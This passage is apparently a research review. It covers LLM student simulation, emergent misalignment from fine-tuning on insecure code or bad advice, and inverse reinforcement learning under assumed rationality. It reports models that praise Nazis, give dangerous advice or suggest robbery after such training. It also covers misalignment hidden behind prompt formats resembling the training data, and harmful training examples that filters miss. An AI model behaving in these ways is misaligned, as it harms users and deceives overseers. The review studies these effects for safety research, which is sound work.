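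| | Records per student | Fidelity: StudentSim | Fidelity: GPT-5.4 | Responsiveness: StudentSim | Responsiveness: GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess moves | 1,000 | 0.52 | 0.23 | 0.91 | 0.72 |
| Essays by learners of English | 73 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Mathematics answers | 153 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.92 | 0.71 |

In chess, StudentSim also beat Maia-2, which scored 0.45 on fidelity. The gain in mathematics is doubtful because it was measured on about 990 answers, and each figure has a sampling error of roughly 1.5 percentage points.

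Responsiveness is a questionable measure of realism because a simulator scores well by reaching the correct answer, whatever the real student would have done. In chess and mathematics, a language model wrote the guidance, so there is no record of how the student would have reacted to it. A simulator that corrected itself after any hint would get a perfect score, although this is the fault that Do and colleagues set out to detect. Giving StudentSim their misaligned feedback would show whether it scores highly because it learns from the lesson.

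Yang and colleagues also used StudentSim to train a chess tutor, rewarding explanations that led the simulated student to a better move. Chess players found no misleading error in 90.5% of this tutor's explanations, compared with 71.6% for a tutor trained with GPT-5.4 as the student. But the StudentSim reward also penalized misdescribing the board, while the GPT-5.4 reward did not. That penalty alone could account for much of the difference.

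Training a model on a misconception can also damage knowledge that the simulated student should still have. *Misconception Acquisition Dynamics in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that as models learned an error, they applied it too widely and became worse at solving other problems correctly. The models couldn't learn misconceptions from final answers alone, however many they saw. They needed the intermediate steps, which many collections of student work leave out.

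### Unlearning, then relearning

*Unlearning* changes a trained model so that it no longer uses selected knowledge. Song, Guo and Lin (2026), in *Simulating Novice Students Using Machine Unlearning and Relearning in Large Language Models*, applied it to a model with 7 billion parameters, using 2,074 multiple-choice questions about Python programming. They trained the model towards plausible wrong answers to questions on 16 chosen concepts, and used other questions to preserve the rest of its knowledge. The original model got about 85% of new questions on the same concepts right. Accuracy on these new questions fell to about 75% after unlearning on 10% of the original questions about those concepts, and below 50% once the share reached 40%.

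The researchers then taught the model again, either with the original answers or through a second model that explained each mistake. Both methods restored part of the lost accuracy, but the more the model had unlearned, the further it stayed below its original level.

Unlearning thus gives fairly fine control over the solve rate, but Song and colleagues don't compare the model's wrong answers with those of real beginners. They say in their abstract that unlearning produces more novice-like answers than prompting does, yet they report no such comparison and leave it to future work. It is also unclear how much the model learned from the coaching. After each explanation, the researchers fine-tuned the model on the dialogue and asked the same question again, so it could have memorised the answer. Asking new questions, and having a coach explain the wrong concept, would test this.

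| Remedy | Main cost | Likely signs of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Role or profile in the prompt | Very little | Solve rates too high, and rising during a conversation |
| Explicit list of skills, with examples | Expert time for each profile and topic | Wrong kinds of error, or scores well below guessing |
| Training on student work | Records from many students, with their working | Errors that spread to other problems, or improvement after any hint |
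| Unlearning and relearning | Fine-tuning for each level of knowledge and again after lessons | Errors real beginners don't make, or recall of an answer without the concept |

### Expert text or training for helpfulness

One explanation for the competence paradox is that models learn mostly from competent writers. Kang and colleagues argue that it is hard to get either pretrained or chat models to ignore knowledge learned from sources such as Wikipedia and open-source books. But forums and homework sites also contain writing by many novices, and Kang and colleagues say, without giving measurements, that pretrained models reproduce many typical human errors, usually at lower rates than people do.

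A model trained on text that includes novices' writing can't necessarily imitate a novice on request. On a forum, a beginner's mistake may appear once and then draw several corrections. Few eight-year-olds post their subtraction online. Teachers write phrases such as "does not understand regrouping" more often than pupils do, so a model may infer from a profile containing such a phrase that the author is competent. These are plausible reasons for the low error rates, but none of these studies measured how much of the training text novices wrote or how often they were identified as novices.

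The other explanation is that later training rewards correct and helpful answers. Binz and colleagues compared pretrained models with their post-trained versions on Psych-201, a collection of 25.9 million responses by about 208,000 people. The models' predictions of human responses were worse by an average of 0.11 standard deviations after training to follow instructions, and by 0.14 after training to reason. The decline after instruction training grew from 0.02 in Alibaba's Qwen2 models to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, even as the pretrained versions improved. Greater consistency in the models' answers doesn't fully explain the decline, because the post-trained models also got worse at picking the most likely response.

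*Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) found that an assistant model with 8 billion parameters predicted users' messages worse than one with 1 billion. In *SimBench* (2025), instruction-tuned models were more accurate than pretrained models on questions where people largely agreed, but less accurate where people disagreed.

Later training probably makes the problem worse without being its main cause. Binz and colleagues found small losses on average, and their experiments didn't involve students with a stated gap in knowledge. Missing information about the individual student may matter more, because text rarely comes with anything like the ratings Maia-2 receives. GPT-4.1 matched more errors when given the summary, with no change to the model or its training, although the summary revealed much of what the student was about to do.

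A direct test would give a pretrained model and its chat version several pages of Raphael's past work, then ask each model the questions that made earlier simulators leak. If only the chat version leaked, the cause would be the training after pretraining. If both leaked, the cause would have to be the pretraining text or information about Raphael missing from the pages.

For now, a pretrained model, or one fine-tuned on student work, is the better starting point for simulating the range of answers in a whole class. For one student with a stated gap, a capable chat model given both instructions and examples is more practical, because following a profile requires following instructions. If a program can work out the student's answer, it should do so instead of the language model. For example, a few lines of code can calculate what Raphael would get for any subtraction problem, and the model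 then only has to put the answer into a child's words.

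## Checking whether a model reads errors as lack of skill or as bad intent

Raphael, the simulated third-grader who answers 351 to 325 − 74, makes an honest mistake. Another pupil might know that the answer is 251 and write 351 to mislead a classmate. The training data would contain the same wrong answer in both cases. A model that learns to predict someone who can't subtract will get other arithmetic problems wrong, while a model that learns to predict someone who misleads people may also give misleading answers about medicine or money.

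One wrong answer seldom separates the two, but a long run of them can. Suppose 70% of programmers are careful, 29% are novices and 1% are saboteurs, and they leave a security hole in 2%, 40% and 95% of their programs, respectively. Bayes' rule gives these probabilities for a programmer whose every program so far has had a hole:

| Flawed programs in a row | Careful | Novice | Saboteur |
|---|---|---|---|
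| None | 70% | 29% | 1% |
| One | 10% | 83% | 7% |
| Five | 0% | 28% | 72% |
| Ten | 0% | 0.5% | 99.5% |

Novices sometimes get things right, so an unbroken run of errors points to sabotage even though saboteurs are rare. This holds only if novices' errors are irregular. Raphael gets nearly every problem that needs borrowing wrong, so a run of wrong answers on them would be weak evidence about his motives. This matters because, in most of the experiments below, every answer in the training data is flawed.

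### Buggy prompts and buggy completions

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), which introduced OpenAI's programming model Codex, reports an early case of a model matching the quality of the code in its prompt. When the prompt contained subtle bugs, such as a loop that ran once too often, Codex wrote worse code than after clean examples. The gap grew with model size, and an instruction to write correct code helped only a little. The researchers doubted that the buggy prompts had simply confused Codex, because its training data from GitHub contained plenty of poor code.

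Careless programmers make small slips like these, so a model can predict more of them just by lowering its estimate of the author's skill, without inferring anything about intent. The researchers suggested labelling training code by quality and then asking the model for high-quality code, much as later work did with expert and novice labels.

Later code models failed in a different way. In *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (2023), four models completed 41% to 55% of programs correctly when the first part was clean, but only 0.5% to 3.1% when it contained a potential bug. In 90% of cases, the models' usual completions were the same with the bug as without it, so code that suited the clean version no longer worked. The models were failing to detect the error rather than imitating a weak programmer.

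Current coding models are far stronger than any of these, so the two results may not hold for them. Anyone relying on a current model should give it the same task after clean code and after buggy code, and check whether it fixes the bug, ignores it or adds new ones.

### Learning which sources are reliable

A model can also learn to treat sources differently while it is still training. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov et al., 2023) replaced the names of 4,000 famous people with meaningless aliases. It then trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on definitions that linked an alias to a person, such as "xyz is Cleopatra", and on questions about the alias, such as what xyz did for a living. Each definition began with one of two random strings. Definitions with the first string always agreed with the answers to the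 questions, and definitions with the second never did.

In a second stage, the model saw only new definitions, all consistent with the answers the researchers would later test. It learned the definitions marked with the reliable string better, answering more questions about them correctly, even though nothing in this stage rewarded doing so. The difference was small but held across 20 runs, and it first became noticeable in models with a billion parameters.

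When the researchers made the strings only 95% reliable as guides, the model relied more on the string than on whether a definition fitted the evidence. It learned false definitions from the usually reliable source better than true ones from the usually unreliable source. The practical danger is that a model can learn the occasional errors of a source with a good record.

How the model does this is unclear. Probes couldn't recover which string had accompanied an alias, so the model probably doesn't look up the source when it answers. More likely, the first stage changed how strongly each kind of definition affected later learning. In one unexplained exception, the model did better on direct questions about who an alias was when the definitions carried a string it had never seen than when they carried the reliable string.

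Joshi and colleagues, whose arithmetic agents appeared in the first section, found signs of a similar grouping in natural text. Before a model had written any of its answer to a TruthfulQA question, a probe could predict whether the answer would be true, with a score of about 65%. Fine-tuning on false answers cut the model's truthfulness on unrelated questions from 39% to 10%. Fine-tuning on two ordinary question-and-answer collections didn't raise truthfulness, so practice at answering questions can't explain the earlier gain from true answers.

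On a second set of misconceptions, training on falsehoods lowered the share of true answers from 54% to 31%, while training on truths raised it only to 59%, a change well within the margin of error. Training on falsehoods therefore generalised further. But a liar and someone who sincerely believes myths would both give false answers, and neither study required the model to distinguish them. The studies are evidence that models track reliability, which is a broader property than honesty.

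### Insecure code, with and without a reason

Betley and colleagues raised the question of intent in 2025, when they fine-tuned GPT-4o and other models on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code and no warning to the user. The models then gave harmful answers on subjects unrelated to programming, including praise for Nazis and dangerous medical advice, an effect called *emergent misalignment*. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) gives the rates as 20% of answers to eight selected questions and 6% of answers to 48 questions that the researchers had fixed in advance.

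Betley and colleagues also trained models on two control sets. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that the user asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as a security class. Neither control produced broad misalignment in their tests.

The second control matters because it keeps the code the same and changes the explanation for it. If bad code itself damaged the model, or taught it to be a poor programmer, both versions should have had the same effect. A teacher's assistant who supplies a requested example is being helpful, whereas someone who slips a security hole into a stranger's program is either incompetent or malicious.

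The control doesn't separate those last two possibilities, because it only compares unexplained flaws with requested ones. Betley and colleagues suggested that the model inferred malice, but testing that would require a third set of answers with the same flaws and clear signs that the programmer was inexperienced.

Later results also weakened the evidence from the control. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, retrained GPT-4.1 on the classroom data and again found almost no misalignment with ordinary prompts. But when they put the same questions inside a request for class materials, 7.1% of answers were misaligned. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with both kinds of prompt. The stated purpose had therefore confined much of the bad behaviour to prompts resembling the training data without preventing it. GPT-4o showed almost no such effect, at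 0.3%.

Nadaf repeated the comparison on a model with 14 billion parameters and found no benefit from the classroom framing. After training on insecure code, 1.8% to 5.2% of the model's answers were misaligned, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% after training on the classroom version. In the first step of training, insecure code pushed the model towards harmful answers slightly more strongly than the classroom version did, as expected, but ordinary harmless chat pushed it more strongly than either.

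### Bad advice and natural mistakes

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) extended the experiment from code to advice. For each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, GPT-4o wrote 6,000 requests with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. Training GPT-4o on either kind of wrong answer made it broadly misaligned, but training it on correct answers didn't. After training on wrong answers about car maintenance, for example, it suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money quickly.

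The OpenAI researchers then compared the model's internal activity before and after training. A second network had split this activity into 2.1 million features. The feature that controlled misalignment most strongly was most active on speech by morally questionable characters. Amplifying this "toxic persona" feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it made the misaligned models behave better. Obviously wrong advice also activated features for sarcasm, as if its author were joking.

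This is good evidence that training on bad advice draws on existing representations of kinds of speaker, but weaker evidence that the model attributed the advice to malice rather than ignorance. The researchers selected features for their effect on misalignment, so they could have missed a feature for an incompetent adviser that also became more active.

In an appendix, they came closest to testing innocent errors by training GPT-4o on mistakes that people had made naturally, including 6,000 vulnerable functions from public software and about 5,000 poor answers to math questions. Among models that remained coherent, fewer than 1% of answers were misaligned, and the toxic persona feature was barely active. We would expect this if models distinguish honest mistakes from sabotage.

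But the human data differed from the synthetic data in more than intent. Training on human writing, good or bad, quickly made GPT-4o incoherent, sometimes within five to ten steps. Excluding incoherent models therefore left only those trained briefly, which may not have learned much from the errors. Using GPT-4o to lightly reword some of the human answers reduced incoherence, so a fairer comparison would use reworded answers throughout.

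### Slips, absurdities and lies

In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) sorted harmless wrong answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sport into five levels by how wrong they were. A mathematics solution at the lowest level might contain a small slip, while one at the highest level made no sense. A 27-billion-parameter model trained on the mildest mathematics errors gave misaligned answers 4% of the time, and one trained on the worst did so more than 60% of the time.

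This pattern is consistent with the model inferring intent, since anyone can make a calculation mistake but few people would sincerely say the Eiffel Tower is in the Gulf of Mexico. It seems to conflict with Wang and colleagues, who found slightly more misalignment after subtle errors than after obvious ones. But their grader counted absurd answers as incoherent, which lowered the misalignment score for obvious errors, and their subtle errors were complete pieces of bad advice rather than small mistakes.

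Villegas-Suarez and colleagues instead attribute their results to a conflict within the model, which learns to state things it still represents as false. To test this, they wrote two training sets for each of 12 false claims about recent events. One set came from instructions to assert the claim and never admit it was false. The other described a world in which the claim was true. Both taught the model to state the falsehood, but the second produced less misalignment for 11 of the 12 claims. Across claims, misalignment was higher when the model's internal representations still favoured the truth.

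Among people, this is the difference between a lie and a mistake. The experiment is therefore the most relevant of the 2026 studies, though it varies what the trained model itself believes rather than what it infers about an author. The two explanations lead to different predictions about training on Raphael's answers. If internal conflict causes misalignment, these answers should cause it, because a capable model knows that 351 is wrong. If the model instead infers that the answers came from a child who can't borrow, it should learn to subtract badly but stay honest.

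Signs of deliberateness also help to predict which data will cause problems. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) had a language model rate, before training, whether a dataset's flaws looked like a coherent and deliberate trait or scattered noise. A forecast based on these ratings and two simpler measures ranked a case that went wrong above one that didn't about 80% of the time, compared with 65% for the best model asked directly. But data with more consistent flaws also give a stronger training signal, so the ratings could predict well even if models infer nothing about intent.

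*Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models can treat bad advice as a sign of incompetence. Training on incorrect advice produced almost no misalignment but lowered performance across subjects, whereas training on an evil character's answers had the opposite effect. The second result is unsurprising, because those answers displayed the malice that the test measured. The first contradicts Wang and colleagues, and it means that models don't always generalise from wrong advice in the same way.

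### Explanations that need no author

Small amounts of misalignment can appear without any bad behaviour in the training data. *Position* (2026), which criticises explaining these results in human terms, reports training models on unusual but harmless preferences. It found that 5.9% of coherent answers were misaligned after training on aesthetic preferences, and 4.5% were misaligned after training on scatological ones. An earlier study found about 4% after training on insecure code. Rates of a few per cent are therefore poor evidence that a model has inferred malice.

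Another possibility is that fine-tuning weakens a model's safety training, as *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) argues. Wang and colleagues' results suggest that this is not the complete explanation. They also used bad advice to fine-tune a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests, and it became about as broadly misaligned as the standard version.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that the trained model's answers tended to be more harmful when the test question was closer to the training data in the original model's internal representation. The average correlation between distance and harm was −0.73. Similarity is a better explanation of which questions get harmful answers than of why changing the reason for the same code should matter.

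Nadaf's strongest evidence for a shared representation of character comes from blocking a small part of the model's activity during training. This reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking a random part of the same size changed nothing. But blocking the chosen part also stopped the model from learning the bad advice. Nadaf had found that part by comparing reckless speakers with cautious ones. A reckless adviser may not intend any harm, so the result points to a representation of character but doesn't show that it represents malice.

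The trained models' descriptions of themselves are equally ambiguous. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, trained versions of one model on six kinds of harmful data. Some versions that gave harmful answers described themselves as misaligned, while others described themselves as aligned. The latter could be misrepresenting their intent, or they could mean well but lack skill.

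The best evidence that models infer intent comes from comparisons that keep the error the same and change the reason for it. These are the classroom control in larger models and the two versions of each false claim, though both have exceptions or another possible explanation. A model could produce the results on buggy prompts and source reliability just by estimating how often an author is right.

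### A test with three matched datasets

No experiment described here compares honest errors, deliberate errors and correct answers while keeping everything else the same. A developer who plans to train on flawed data can make that comparison on a small scale.

1. Write the three sets from the same questions, and use the same wrong answers in both error sets. The evidence about the author should come from the surrounding text. In the honest set, 351 might follow two earlier problems with the same borrowing mistake. In the deliberate set, it might follow two harder problems solved correctly. Stating the motive outright would teach deceit directly and leave nothing to infer. The share of wrong answers must also match, because an unbroken run of errors is itself a sign of intent.

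2. Put the surrounding text in the prompt and train only on the answers. Have one model reword all of them, so that style doesn't differ between sets, and train each version several times for the same number of steps. Then confirm that the models trained on errors do give the wrong answers. If they don't, good behaviour elsewhere means little.

3. Test outside the trained subject, with separate scores for knowledge, harm and coherence. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), which covers eight models and 13 datasets, deception rose most consistently, but coherence fell in every model and ability fell in some. A single score would mix these changes. Multiple-choice questions are useful for measuring knowledge, because Villegas-Suarez and colleagues' models still favoured true answers there after learning to write false ones.

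| Result in other subjects | Likely reading |
|---|---|
| More wrong answers in every format, no more harmful ones | The model generalised a lack of skill |
| Knowledge intact, but more deceptive or harmful answers | The model generalised bad intent |
| No change | The model learned the errors only in their own subject |
| Incoherent answers | Training damaged the model, so the test is uninformative |

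4. Repeat the harmful-answer test with prompts that resemble the training data. Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations until it made up 20% of the data. GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time with normal prompts, but 22.3% of the time when asked to format its answers as Python strings.

5. Add a fourth set of harmless but unusual answers, to measure how much misalignment any odd training causes. Small differences need many answers. Telling a 4% rate from a 6% rate with reasonable confidence takes about 1,900 independent answers per set, and repeated answers to the same few questions aren't independent.

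6. Check whether a few examples cause most of the effect. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), one selection of 5% of the bad data led to a misalignment rate of 20%, and another led to as much as 60%. An ordinary content filter is unlikely to find such examples if they look harmless. The one that Villegas-Suarez and colleagues tried flagged at most 2.2% of any of their false-claim datasets. A reviewer should look instead for wrong answers from authors who show elsewhere that they know the right one.

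## Inferring goals from behaviour with an assumed level of rationality

Telling an honest mistake from a deliberate one means working out what someone wants from what they do. Inverse reinforcement learning does this by calculation, and the analyst has to state in advance how skilled the person is. Ordinary reinforcement learning runs the other way, from a known reward function to behaviour that earns a high reward. A Bayesian version of the inverse problem has four steps:

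1. List the possible reward functions and give each a prior probability.
2. Choose a model of the demonstrator, which gives the probability of each action for an agent with a particular reward function.
3. For each reward function, multiply together the probabilities of all the recorded actions.
4. Combine the results with the prior probabilities by Bayes' rule.

In symbols,

P(R | data) ∝ P(R) × Π over recorded (s, a) of P(a | s, R)

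The usual model for P(a | s, R) is the Boltzmann formula, which values each action as if the agent had reward function R and acted optimally afterwards. Computing these values is slow in large problems because it means solving a planning problem for every candidate R. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by inferring the values first. An action's reward is then its value minus the discounted value of the best next action.

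The result is a probability for each reward function, which is more useful than a single best guess. In one of Bajgar and colleagues' examples, an agent must decide whether to cross a square whose reward it doesn't know, and the only demonstration is consistent with crossing or going round. Using the average inferred reward, crossing has a value of 8.0 and the detour 5.2, so crossing is better. A cautious agent that subtracts two standard deviations gets a value of only 2.7 for crossing, so it goes round.

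Economists use almost the same calculation under the name dynamic discrete choice. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey of both fields, describes how researchers inferred Danish car buyers' preferences from their purchases under one high tax rate, then used those preferences to predict the effects of rates Denmark had never tried. A model that only copied past behaviour couldn't have made those predictions. The largest application Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps, where researchers fitted a model with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved route quality by 16% to 24%.

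Machine-learning researchers often treat the randomness in the formula as the agent's error, while economists assume that people choose optimally using information the researcher can't see. A driver who takes the slow road to pick up a friend will look careless to an observer who doesn't know about the friend. A low β can therefore reflect the observer's ignorance rather than the agent's lack of skill.

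### What choices reveal about the strength of a preference

With two options, the Boltzmann formula rearranges to

ln(P(A) / P(B)) = β × (value of A − value of B)

If someone picks A over B 80% of the time, the log-odds of that choice are ln(0.8 / 0.2), or 1.39. The gap in value is then 1.39 if β is 1 and 0.28 if β is 5, and both fit the choices equally well. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, notes that no set of axioms can determine β, and that a claim about its right value has no meaning until somebody fixes the scale of the rewards.

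The assumed value of β often doesn't matter. If the analyst only wants to know which option one person prefers, every positive β gives the same answer. More generally, Skalse and Abate (2022) prove in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that if the demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational and the analyst is wrong only about β, then with unlimited data the inferred reward function still ranks every possible policy in the right order.

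The assumed level of rationality matters when the observer compares people. Suppose two people both value A over B by 0.5. The skilled one (β = 5) picks A 92% of the time, and the unskilled one (β = 0.5) picks it 56% of the time. An observer who assumes β = 5 for both infers a gap of 0.5 for the first person and 0.05 for the second, so the second person's preference counts at a tenth of its strength. Now suppose the skilled person prefers B by 0.3 instead, and an assistant has to choose one option for both of them. A is better by 0.2 in total, but the observer's estimates make B better by 0.25, so an assistant that relies on them chooses B, the skilled person's preference.

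The example takes for granted that 0.5 means the same for both people, which their choices alone can't establish.

The assumed β also matters when data are scarce, because the prior then sets the scale of the gap. Suppose the observer knows that the gap is either +1 or −1, with equal probability, and sees one choice of A. The probability that the person prefers A rises to 62% if the observer assumes β = 0.5, and to 99.3% if the observer assumes β = 5. With the higher β, a single slip by an unskilled person would convince the observer of the wrong preference.

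### Noise and systematic error

In all these examples the person still picks the better option more than half the time, but someone with a false belief may not. Suppose a traveller wants the faster of two trains, A and B. A is faster, but the traveller picks B 80% of the time because of an old timetable. An observer who assumes β = 1 concludes that the traveller values B 1.39 more than A. Assuming a different positive β changes the size of this difference but not its sign, and observing more journeys only makes the observer more certain that the traveller prefers B.

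| Demonstrator | True preference for A | Picks A | Preference inferred with β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled (β = 5) | 0.5 | 92% | 0.5 |
| Unskilled (β = 0.5) | 0.5 | 56% | 0.05 |
| Skilled, but believes that A and B are the other way round | 0.28 | 20% | −0.28 |

Noise that an observer doesn't model makes a preference look weaker, and a false belief that the observer doesn't model can make it look reversed. For example, the observer would infer that beginners who play the knight to f6 and get mated prefer attacking a queen to staying in the game. The observer can correct this by calculating the value of each option from what the person believed. If a traveller takes the slower train B because an old timetable listed it as faster, the choice shows a wish for speed, but the observer has to know about the timetable to infer this.

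A cheaper remedy is to give less weight to choices that look biased. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, do this for reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains language models on people's choices between pairs of responses. Developers normally use one fixed β for every comparison. Horter and colleagues have a language model estimate the probability D that a cognitive bias influenced the person's choice, and then set

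β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k × (θ − D)))

Here θ is the level of suspicion at which β falls to one half, and k sets how sharply it falls. The estimate depends on the response the person chose as well as the question, so someone who avoids a well-known trap keeps a high β. In their main tests, biased preferences outnumbered sound ones three to one. They report that the resulting models chose unbiased responses more often and got no worse at unrelated tasks.

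This β is never negative, so the method can ignore a biased comparison but can't treat it as evidence for the opposite answer. It relies on the quarter of comparisons that were sound. Because biased comparisons outnumber sound ones three to one, the method favours the right answer only if it gives the biased ones less than a third of the β it gives the sound ones. The researchers also constructed the biased preferences from questions with a known bias, whereas ordinary feedback may contain biases that the judging model shares.

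People who are still learning make both systematic and random errors. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) models a learner who makes Boltzmann-rational choices based on an estimate of the rewards that starts out wrong and converges on the truth. The learner's early choices can therefore be systematically wrong, while later ones are only noisy. The paper points out that Boltzmann rationality is not in itself a model of learning. An analyst who fits one reward function to a beginner's whole history treats early misunderstandings as preferences.

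### Why imperfect behaviour can reveal more

An agent that always takes the better option shows which option it prefers, but not by how much. An agent with β = 1 picks A 62% of the time if A is better by 0.5 and 88% of the time if A is better by 2, so we can infer the size of the difference from how often it errs.

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, prove that an irrational agent's behaviour can reveal more about its goals than a rational agent's. In their example, an agent chooses between an action worth nothing and an action worth θ, a whole number from 1 to some maximum. A perfectly rational agent always takes the second action, so its behaviour carries no information about θ. A Boltzmann-rational agent with rationality β takes it with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−βθ)), which is different for every θ, so θ can be determined exactly from its policy.

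The proof assumes that the observer knows the agent's exact choice probabilities, and estimating them can take a lot of data. For example, at β = 1, an agent with θ = 9 errs about once in 8,100 choices, and one with θ = 10 errs about once in 22,000. A perfect agent's choices can also show how much more it values one option than another, if the options vary. Someone who chooses A over B plus £3, but chooses B plus £4 over A, values A between £3 and £4 more than B.

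Varying the environment helps in a similar way. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cite proofs that demonstrations in one environment only partly determine a reward function, and that demonstrations in two sufficiently different environments can remove the ambiguity. Their method picks the environment where the next demonstration would be most informative. It needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives they tried.

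Chan and colleagues also simulated eight kinds of irrationality, including short-sightedness, optimism and overestimating one's control over chance events. The observer knew the kind of irrationality and its exact degree. In small random environments, seven of the eight kinds, each at its most favourable degree, let the observer infer goals better than perfect rationality did. The exception was a bias based on prospect theory, in which losses weigh more than gains. Many other degrees made inference worse, so the simulations show only that irrationality can help.

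In a driving example from Chan and colleagues, a short-sighted driver reveals more about their goals than a far-sighted one. The driver wants to merge into the next lane, and an observer tries to infer which of four possible weights the driver puts on speed. A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges between two cars whatever the weight, so the observer learns almost nothing (0.004 nats, where identifying the weight completely would take 1.39). A driver who plans only three steps ahead merges in the same place if speed matters little, but swerves off the road to overtake if it matters a lot. The observer then learns 0.70 nats, about as much as ruling out two of the four weights. Chan and colleagues suggest that people could even learn to demonstrate tasks short-sightedly on purpose.

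### How much a wrong model costs

The same study found that inference was much less accurate when the observer treated these agents as merely noisy. When the observer assumed Boltzmann rationality with β = 10, the inferred probabilities could be worse than the prior, so the observer would have done better to ignore the behaviour. In one example, a short-sighted agent walks to a nearby reward because a larger one lies beyond its planning horizon, and the observer concludes that the distant reward can't be much larger. Assuming the right kind of irrationality but the wrong degree was often much better than assuming noise, and so was assuming the wrong kind of short-sightedness.

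Skalse and Abate's proofs fit this pattern. They show which mistaken assumptions about the demonstrator still produce a reward function with the correct optimal policies, and which still produce one that ranks all policies correctly.

- The Boltzmann model finds the right best policies as long as the demonstrator takes every action sometimes and the best action most often. The exact pattern of errors doesn't matter.
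- For the complete ranking, the Boltzmann model tolerates a wrong β and nothing else.
- A model that assumes perfect choice tolerates no error at all.
- None of the standard models tolerates a wrong belief about how the environment works, or a wrong discount factor, which is the fraction of its value that a reward keeps for each step of delay.

The discount factor is the most troubling assumption, because analysts often pick it by convention. Suppose a person with a discount factor of 0.9 takes 1 point now over 2 points ten steps later, because the later points are worth only 0.70 to them now. An observer who assumes that the person chooses optimally with a factor of 0.99 would conclude that the later reward is at most 1.11 points, rather than 2. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) extends the analysis to a much wider class of behavioural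 models and argues that no realistic model of human behaviour will ever be free of such errors.

Skalse and Abate require exact agreement, so their negative results don't show that a slightly wrong discount factor does much harm. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) studies how the error in the inferred reward grows with the error in the human model. In the worst case, when actions are continuous, one can always construct a demonstrator who is almost indistinguishable from the assumed one but whose true reward is very far from the inferred one. This demonstrator has an extreme preference for exactly the actions that happen to be in the data, which real people are unlikely to have.

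Their positive result excludes such cases by requiring behaviour to change smoothly and consistently with the reward. Roughly, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate better must never switch them to vanilla. Then

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2 / c) × average divergence between the true and assumed policies

The divergence is measured in the situations the demonstrator visits. The constant c is larger when behaviour responds more strongly to the reward. For a Boltzmann choice between two options, c is the smallest possible value of β² × p × (1 − p), where p is the probability of the better option. If the gap can be as large as 1, the multiplier 2/c is about 10 at β = 1 and about 440 at β = 10. The guarantee is therefore weakest for nearly perfect demonstrators, whose behaviour barely changes with the size of the reward.

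Hong and colleagues also bound the divergence that a wrong discount factor can cause, but the bound can be too loose to be useful. With four actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.9 and 0.99, it is 720 nats, which rules out almost nothing. In their experiments, though, small errors in the model of the demonstrator led to small errors in the inferred reward. These experiments used grid mazes and a moon-landing game, with simulated demonstrators who were short-sighted, misjudged the physics or were still learning.

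They then collected landings from ten people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The unknown reward was the position of the landing pad, so an observer who assumed competent flying would probably place the pad too close to the starting point. As the researchers blended more of the recorded human behaviour into an expert model, the inferred position became steadily more accurate. But this blend was certain to end at the right answer, whereas a researcher who improves a model by guesswork might correct one bias while leaving another that had been cancelling it out.

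Bajgar and colleagues simulated experts at four levels of β, from almost random to optimal, and analysed each expert's behaviour assuming each of the four levels in turn, with 1, 7 or 15 demonstrations. With few demonstrations, the method did best when it assumed the expert was less rational than it really was. With more demonstrations, the right β mattered more, but a slight underestimate was still safer than an overestimate. This fits the one-choice example above, since too high a β makes every mistake look deliberate. They scored the learner by the probability it gave to the expert's best action, which is only indirect evidence about the inferred goals. Villin and colleagues' guarantees also still hold when β is wrong, but with an extra error that grows as the expert departs further from the assumed optimum.

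### When people attend to some goals more than others

A single wrong β does no harm to the ranking of one person's options because it rescales all of that person's preferences equally. This breaks down if the person pursues some goals more carefully than others. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, give each feature of a task its own rationality parameter:

P(trajectory) ∝ exp(Σ over features i of βᵢ × θᵢ × φᵢ)

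φᵢ measures a feature of the trajectory, such as distance from a laptop, and θᵢ is how much the person cares about it. Suppose someone carrying coffee cares equally about keeping the cup upright and staying away from the laptop, but concentrates on the cup, with a β of 5 for the cup and 0.5 for the laptop. An observer who assumes 5 for both infers that the laptop matters a tenth as much. A robot with those weights would pass too close to the laptop to gain a little steadiness.

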